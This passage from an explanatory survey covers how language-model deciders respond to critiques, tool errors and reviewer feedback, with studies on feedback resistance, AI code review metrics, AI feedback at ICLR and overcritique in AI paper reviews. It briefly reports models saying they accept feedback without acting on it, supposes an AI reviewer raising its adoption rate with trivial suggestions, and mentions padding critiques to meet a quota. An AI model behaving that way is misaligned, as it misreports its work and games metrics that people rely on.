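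It is less clear whether confidence explains why models resist feedback. The paper's first version ruled this out because the average probability of the words in a model's first answer didn't predict whether feedback would work. A later version measured confidence by *semantic entropy*, which is low when a model's repeated answers to a question have the same meaning. By that measure, confident answers were harder to correct. More than 95% of the time, the models also stated that they understood the feedback and were willing to change, so a decider's stated acceptance of a critique is weak evidence that it will act on it.

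Making the model's output more random in later rounds barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

### When outside feedback works

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) found that models used feedback well on a different kind of task. Gemini 3 Flash took good replies to 500 difficult requests and made four faulty versions of each, planting an error in a different way each time. In one case it deleted the condition from a database command, so it erased every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the 2,000 faulty replies, with and without feedback on the error. The researchers repeated the comparison on 1,000 real conversations in which a user had complained.

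The last column is calculated from the paper's percentages. It shows how much feedback reduced the number of issues left unresolved.

| Model | Replies | Resolved without feedback | Resolved with feedback | Reduction in unresolved issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | Planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Real complaints | 70% | 89% | 63% |
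| Qwen3-8B | Real complaints | 26% | 53% | 36% |

The small model gained far more points than the large one, but it had far more left to fix. As a share of what was left, its gain was slightly smaller than the large model's on planted errors and much smaller on real complaints. Its 35-point gain is also hard to reconcile with the paper's count of 574 replies that the small model fixed with feedback but not without it. Out of 2,000 replies, that count allows a gain of at most 29 points, unless the researchers left some replies out.

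The large model had an advantage because it had also planted the errors. A model also labeled each issue as resolved or unresolved. Its labels matched human labels well on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but poorly on real complaints (0.24), so the lower two rows are much less certain.

A comparison of overall quality would not have shown the benefit of feedback. When another model compared the large model's two revisions of each faulty reply, it preferred the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, and the rest were ties. To find out whether a decider acted on advice, a developer has to check the specific point the advice raised.

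### Repeating a call that has just failed

An agent can also receive feedback from its tools, such as an error message after a failed call. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how likely a model was to write a particular call before it had failed, and how likely it was to write the same call after the failure appeared in the agent's transcript. The study tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) on simulated tool calls and on repairing short programs.

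All six models were more likely to repeat a call after it failed. Among four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. When the models wrote their single most likely next action, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. The initial figures are low partly because Gumaan created the failed calls by altering correct ones, so the models wouldn't necessarily have chosen them.

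To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without reporting success or failure. Most of the increase remained. About 83% of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, where the model tended to copy it. The error message had little effect either way. In program repair, it pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, so they were not simply failing to read the message, but the copied text had a much stronger effect.

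Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and stopped the exact repetitions. Telling the model not to repeat the call left the probability of repetition about the same. Deleting the failed attempt was the worst option. It multiplied exact repetitions by 2.6 because the model then received the same prompt that had produced the mistake. The study has one author, and its models are much smaller than those in most agents, so a developer should check for the effect before redesigning anything.

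### How a model can be both stubborn and easily swayed

Gemma abandoned 85% of its answers when an imaginary advisor disagreed, yet stronger models rejected feedback based on the answer key for ten rounds. These results are compatible, partly because the tasks differed. The latitude test had only one other option, so the advice supplied a complete new answer. In *Feedback Friction*, the model had to work out the new answer itself, and could change its answer in every round and still be wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' planted errors were easier to fix because they were small changes to good replies.

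The studies also measure different sets of answers. The latitude test counts every first answer, including many that the model was unsure of. In *Feedback Friction*, a question leaves the loop as soon as the model gets it right, so the answers that change easily drop out in the first few rounds. The plateau describes the most resistant errors, which are all that remain by the tenth round. The steep rise before it shows that the same models often used feedback.

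Confidence may connect the two results. Gemma's threshold is abrupt, so the same model can give in almost every time when it is unsure and almost never when it is sure. If other models behave similarly, repeated feedback will correct their uncertain errors and leave the confident ones. The semantic entropy result fits this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it by giving the same models both kinds of task.

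The setups also differ in whether the model can see its draft. Gemma changed its answer after disagreement less than half as often when it could see that answer, and the models in *Feedback Friction* saw all their earlier attempts. Kumaran and colleagues found that the effect depended on whose answer it was, while Gumaan found that the mere presence of the text caused most of the harm. Gumaan's explanation may apply mainly to very small models, but either explanation would make a model less likely to change a draft it can see.

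### What a designer can change

The decider should be more willing to change its draft if the draft is hidden or presented as another model's work. That helps only if the reviewer is much more reliable than the decider. Hiding Gemma's first answer changed the model from slightly overconfident to very underconfident, so leaving the answer visible was better in that test. For an agent, a description of a failed action may work better than the exact text or nothing.

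A designer can also tell the decider how reliable the reviewer is. Gemma's behaviour suggests that models will use this information, though not accurately. For a reviewer that approves or rejects drafts, the figure to give is how much more often it rejects wrong drafts than right ones, not its overall accuracy. The reviewer in the invented log of 40 tasks rejected 75% of wrong drafts and 12.5% of right ones, so its objection should multiply the odds that a draft is wrong by six. If the decider was 60% confident in its draft, its confidence should fall to 20%. If it was 95% confident, it should fall only to 76%, and the decider should normally keep the draft. This assumes that the reviewer is equally reliable whether the decider is confident in a draft or not, which a developer can check by calculating the reviewer's rejection rates separately for the two groups.

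Giving reasons helps when the decider can act on them. In *Feedback Friction*, Llama 4 Maverick finished with 73.3% of the AIME problems right when it received detailed feedback. That was 26.7 points (eight of the 30 problems) more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, where a model can also progress by eliminating options, the difference was 10.6 points. Instructions about how to treat the advice have worked less well. Gumaan's ban on repetition had little effect, and making a solver acknowledge its reviewer's critique lowered uptake in the mathematics pipeline described earlier.

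*Feedback Friction* and the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave feedback only on answers that needed fixing, so neither can show whether a more responsive decider would also follow more mistaken advice. Tanveer's solver mostly did not follow mistaken advice. To compare two designs, a developer can run both on the same wrong drafts with correct objections and the same right drafts with mistaken objections, then weight the two results by how often each case occurs in real use.

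## Reviewing work that has no answer key

Nobody can mark a research plan, a peer review or a report as simply right or wrong, and code that passes its tests may still contain faults the tests miss. A developer therefore can't calculate repair and damage rates for such work directly, and has to look for other signs that a critique improved it.

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
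| Comments adopted | The decider accepted the comment | Whether the comment was right, and whether anything important changed |
| Edits traced to a comment | The comment probably led to a particular change | Whether the change was an improvement |
| Blind ratings before and after | Readers prefer the revised version | Errors that readers can't see, and how much revision without a critique would have helped |
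| Later defects | Which problems mattered in use | Defects that nobody has found yet |
| Seeded faults | Whether the reviewer finds known errors | Natural errors, which are often harder to find |

Suppose a report recommends that a city buy electric buses, and a reviewer objects that it leaves out the cost of chargers. The writer adds a sentence saying that charger costs are outside the report's scope. The comment clearly led to the edit, and readers may prefer the more candid version, but the recommendation still depends on an incomplete calculation. To detect this, a developer has to record the recommendation and the calculation behind it separately from the wording.

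Defects found later are the closest measure of what a team cares about, but they can take months to appear. Teams also tend to review their riskiest changes most carefully, so reviewed code may have more defects than unreviewed code even if the review helps. Assigning reviews at random avoids this second problem.

### Adopted and resolved code comments

Code review platforms record every comment and edit, so they provide plenty of data on adoption. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) defines the adoption rate as the share of a reviewer's code suggestions that developers add to the code. The rate covers only comments that propose specific code, which appeared in 113,684 of the 278,790 review conversations collected. A request to redesign a component usually contains no specific code, so it doesn't count even if the developer acts on it.

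*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) analyzed automated reviewers on GitHub and found that developers left many AI comments unaddressed, especially vague ones. They were more likely to act on concise, specific comments. Those comments may be better, but small requests are also easier to carry out. An AI reviewer could raise its adoption rate by suggesting clearer variable names and never questioning the design. The paper also found that a comment can prompt useful reflection without an immediate edit, a benefit that the adoption rate doesn't count.

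Published rates can measure different things. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites two examples. In a deployment at the appliance maker Beko, developers resolved 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments. At Google, developers used a model's suggested edits to address 7.5% of all reviewer comments. Neither rate measures how many faults the developers fixed.

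A "resolved" comment may not even mean that the fault is gone. In an example adapted from Alenezi, a reviewer notices that a function accepts an order quantity of −3, although it should reject zero and all negative numbers. The code then goes through four revisions:

1. The developer reformats the lines, which makes the comment "outdated" but leaves the fault.
2. The developer adds a check that rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero.
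3. The developer fixes the check completely.
4. A change elsewhere in the program makes the function accept zero again.

Counting outdated comments as resolved would indicate success from the first revision, but the code is correct only after the third.

Alenezi tested such rules on 441 faults in small, artificial Python programs. The outdated-comment rule wrongly marked the fault as resolved in 72.9% of cases where it was still present. A rule that stopped checking after the first apparent fix missed every fault that came back. Repeating the checks whenever relevant code changed caught 80.4% of the returning faults, with a false-resolution rate of 11%. Alenezi built the programs' histories to include partial fixes and relapses, so these figures don't estimate how often faults marked as resolved remain in real code.

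### AI feedback at a scientific conference

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at ICLR 2025, a major AI conference, that tested AI feedback on peer reviewers who were free to ignore it. The researchers randomly selected about half of 44,831 reviews to receive feedback from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted private comments on vague criticisms, points the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks, but it did not suggest new criticisms.

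| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who revised their review | 9.4% | 26.6% |
| Average words added | 7 | 21 |
| Reviewers who changed a score before the authors replied | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Reviewers who changed a score after the authors replied | 30.6% | 31.7% |
| Papers accepted | 30.8% | 32.3% |

Judging by the control group, about a third of the revisions would probably have happened anyway, but the feedback clearly led some reviewers to revise. The 26.6% revision rate leaves out 3,521 selected reviews that received no feedback, mostly because the system judged that they needed none. Even if none of those reviewers revised, 22.4% of the whole selected group did, 13 points more than in the control group.

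Claude also judged which suggestions the reviewers had used. By its count, reviewers who revised used 12,222 of the 18,322 suggestions they received, or two-thirds. But most reviewers didn't revise, so reviewers as a whole used only 17.7% of all suggestions. Both figures are correct, but reporting only the first would make the feedback look far more influential.

An adopted suggestion may change little, as one published example shows. A reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method only on image classification. The system suggested asking how the method might apply to other visual tasks and what challenges would arise. The reviewer kept the complaint and added both questions word for word. This gave the authors a clearer request, but the reviewer's opinion of the paper may not have changed.

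Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose only reviews whose writers had used more than 60% of the suggestions, so this result describes successful cases. The revisions were also longer, and Thakkar and colleagues cite evidence that length strongly influences raters. Comparing them with the control group's revisions would have shown how much people improve their reviews unprompted. The control group also received no placebo, such as a general reminder to be specific.

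The 1.5-point difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. If the researchers split the papers into equal thirds as planned, with one third receiving no feedback, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 3.3 points. The experiment therefore rules out a large change in the share of papers accepted, but not a change in which papers the conference accepted. If the feedback had caused 100 papers to replace 100 others, the acceptance rate would have stayed the same. Even a clear change in decisions wouldn't show that the new decisions were better.

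Researchers can also ask reviewers what they thought of the advice. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Review* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) did this in a live review process, using surveys and interviews. Such answers can reveal why people ignore advice, but the essay experiment described earlier showed that they are a poor measure of improvement.

### A critic that changed the methods but not the question

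A critique of a research plan can change which question the researcher chooses or how they answer it. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, recorded both kinds of change in five runs of an autonomous research system. In each run, an agent running GPT-6.1 Sol wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions and sent its top five to a critic running GPT-6 Astra. The agent then decided which of the critic's points to accept, chose a question, carried out the study and wrote a paper.

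The critic raised 21 to 26 points per run. The "adopted" column includes points that the agent adopted only in part.

| Study | Points | Adopted | Points on the chosen question | Main change to the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree cover | 26 | 22 | 9 | Measured false alarms and missed changes |
| Temperature forecasts | 26 | 21 | 7 | Compared results with an exact distribution |
| Swiss crop diversity | 23 | 13 | 7 | Used farmers' declarations instead of a classified map |
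| Small wetlands | 23 | 19 | 6 | Added a control that used only images |
| Wetland water levels | 21 | 14 | 6 | Tested what satellite data added to a strong baseline |

The critique never changed which question the agent chose, but it changed how the agent compared or measured things in every run.

The adoption rate is a poor measure of either kind of influence. The agent adopted 89 of 119 points (75%), but only 35 of the 119 concerned the questions it went on to study, so at least 54 of the adopted points concerned questions it dropped. Those points could have influenced which questions it chose, but they couldn't directly improve the final papers.

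The rules partly explain why the choice never changed. The agent could rescore its candidates after reading the critique, but the rules barred it from using the critic's rankings or proposals for new topics as grounds for accepting or rejecting one. Five runs are also too few to show that a change is rare. Even if the critique changed the choice in 45% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no changes in five.

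Adopting the critic's point didn't always remove the underlying problem. In the crop study, the critic objected that using the same classified map to calibrate and test the method would hide the map's errors. The agent switched to farmers' declarations. A later reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, found that a single database of declarations supplied both the true values and the labels used to audit them.

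This reviewer checked the finished drafts and reran their analyses. The agent accepted all 40 of the reviewer's findings at least in part, and one changed a paper's main conclusion. In the study of wetland water levels, scrambled satellite data had produced effects as large as those from the real data, but the abstract still reported an improvement. The agent rewrote the abstract to state that the study had not established an improvement. A review can therefore strongly influence a paper's conclusion without changing its research question.

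The study doesn't show how much either stage improved the papers, because Fujimura ran no version without them and collected no before-and-after ratings. Two other AI models gave the final papers average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the paper's main answer partly predictable from its study design. This is a weakness in the choice of question, which the critique had left unchanged.

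A better test would measure the two kinds of influence separately. To test the choice, a developer can save the agent's state before the critique and continue from it many times, half with the critique and half without. If the critique affects the choice, the choices should differ more between the two groups than within each group. To test the execution, the developer can keep the question the same and have experts do a blind comparison of plans written with and without the critique.

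### Work that a program can partly test

For some work, software can check part of the result. In *WebLoop*, a system for building web pages, a program opens each page in a browser and tests whether its features work. The critic sees only the page's requirements and code. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, score its critiques partly by their effect:

helpfulness = average score of several revisions made with the critique − score of the draft

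Suppose a draft scores 40 and three revisions based on one critique score 46, 39 and 47. The average is 44, so the critique's helpfulness is 4. Averaging makes the result less dependent on a single lucky revision. But that figure also includes the second-pass effect. If revisions without a critique would have averaged 43, the critique added only one point.

Meng and colleagues trained two versions of a 9-billion-parameter model, one to write, critique and revise web pages and the other to write and revise them without critiques. They tested both versions on two sets of web-page tasks.

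| Training | WebRise, draft | WebRise, revised | WebGen-Bench, draft | WebGen-Bench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without critiques | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |
| With critiques | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |

The version trained with critiques finished 1.5 points ahead on WebRise and 12.2 points ahead on WebGen-Bench. Most of that lead was already in its drafts. On WebRise, revision added 2.4 points with critiques and 4.4 without them. On WebGen-Bench, it added 4.7 and 4.1 points. These gains aren't perfectly comparable, because better drafts leave less to fix. But the results suggest that, as with the reflections studied by Kang and colleagues, the critiques helped mainly by improving what the model learned in training. The tests check only whether the pages work, not whether a critique made them clearer or more pleasant to use.

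### Missing criticism and unfounded criticism

A review can miss a serious flaw or allege one that doesn't exist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, measure these failures separately for AI reviews of scientific papers:

- *Major omission* is the share of papers whose review misses a serious flaw or leaves a serious question unresolved.
- *Major overcritique* is the share of papers whose review contains a serious criticism that it should drop or substantially narrow.

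Correcting a review that overlooks a missing baseline means adding a criticism, whereas correcting a review that wrongly claims a model was tested on its training data means removing that claim.

The researchers' system, EquiReview-R, starts with a review from E3, an existing AI reviewer. It weighs the paper's evidence for and against each criticism, then keeps, narrows, merges or removes that criticism. It then searches for flaws the review missed. Because this takes about three times as many model calls as E3 alone, the researchers added a matched-compute baseline that used the extra calls to repeat E3's search for flaws. They tested all three versions on 271 AI papers.

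| | E3 | E3 with matched compute | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per paper | 8.0 | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Criticisms per review | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Major omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |
| Major overcritique | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |

EquiReview-R reduced overcritique by 7.4 points compared with ordinary E3 (95% interval 3.1 to 11.6). Extra computation doesn't explain the gain, because the matched-compute version had more than twice EquiReview-R's overcritique rate. The study was designed to show that EquiReview-R was not meaningfully worse on omission, and it did.

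Overcritique fell partly because there were fewer criticisms, any of which could be unfounded. If each criticism had the same independent chance of being a serious false one, deleting criticisms at random until 12.9 remained would reduce overcritique to about 12%. The actual rate was 8.1%, which suggests that the system chose well which criticisms to remove or narrow. Its coverage of known flaws also barely changed, at 95.1% compared with 95.4% for E3.

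A test with planted flaws supports this. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the flaws and raised false concerns about 3.3% of the clean copies. The matched-compute version found 96.7% of the flaws but raised false concerns about 10.8% of the clean copies, so counting only the flaws found would have favoured the worse reviewer.

The main weakness is that models made all the judgements. Two GPT-5.6 models assessed each criticism, and a third from the same family settled the 30.3% of items on which they disagreed. The two agreed less often on whether a criticism was serious than on whether it was valid. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' errors may be correlated. Nobody revised the papers using the reviews, so the study measures the quality of the criticism and not its effect on the papers.

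### Asking for exactly three flaws

Some prompts require a fixed number of criticisms. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write a project plan, identify exactly three flaws in it, and correct them all. They fixed the number to prevent the model from returning an empty critique. The same model then judged the revised plan better than the draft in all ten trials.

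This is weak evidence that the critique helped. All ten trials used the same planning task, and the study did not include a revision made without a critique for comparison. The published judging prompt labels the two plans "control" and "method", so the judge was not blind. Freeman and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may have named three matters of style just to satisfy the instruction.

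Requiring a fixed number of criticisms per draft suits few sets of drafts. Suppose that of 100 reports, 50 have no flaws, 30 have one, and 20 have four. A reviewer that must name exactly three flaws per report writes 300 criticisms. At most 90 of them can identify separate real flaws, so at least 210 are trivial, repeated or invented. The reviewer must also omit at least one real flaw in each of the 20 worst reports.

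The requirement also means that every report receives three objections, so the number of objections can't distinguish a good report from a bad one. The revising model in this study was told to correct every flaw. A decider given that instruction may then damage sound work, much as the coding agents in *Fixed or Deleted?* made unnecessary edits to code that was already correct.

A safer prompt lets the reviewer list up to three serious flaws, with evidence for each, or answer "none". Allowing "none" makes rubber-stamping possible again, so the developer should test the prompt on clean drafts and on drafts with deliberately added flaws.

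### Critiques for human evaluators

Critiques can also help a person decide whether work is good enough. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested model critics on code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. Both experiments used much older models than those available now.

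The person's ability to reject bad criticism still matters with newer models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Seungone Kim and colleagues, in which scientists assessed human and AI criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. The AI reviewers found problems that people had missed, but they were too critical about minor points. They also often made the same criticisms as one another, so many of a second AI reviewer's comments may add nothing new.

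An experiment on such critiques should count both the real flaws that people find and the false ones that they accept. Suppose an evaluator working alone finds four of a report's ten flaws and reports one that doesn't exist. With a critique, the evaluator finds six but reports four that don't exist, so the share of reported flaws that are real falls from 80% to 60%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed flaw does and how much work a false one creates for the author.
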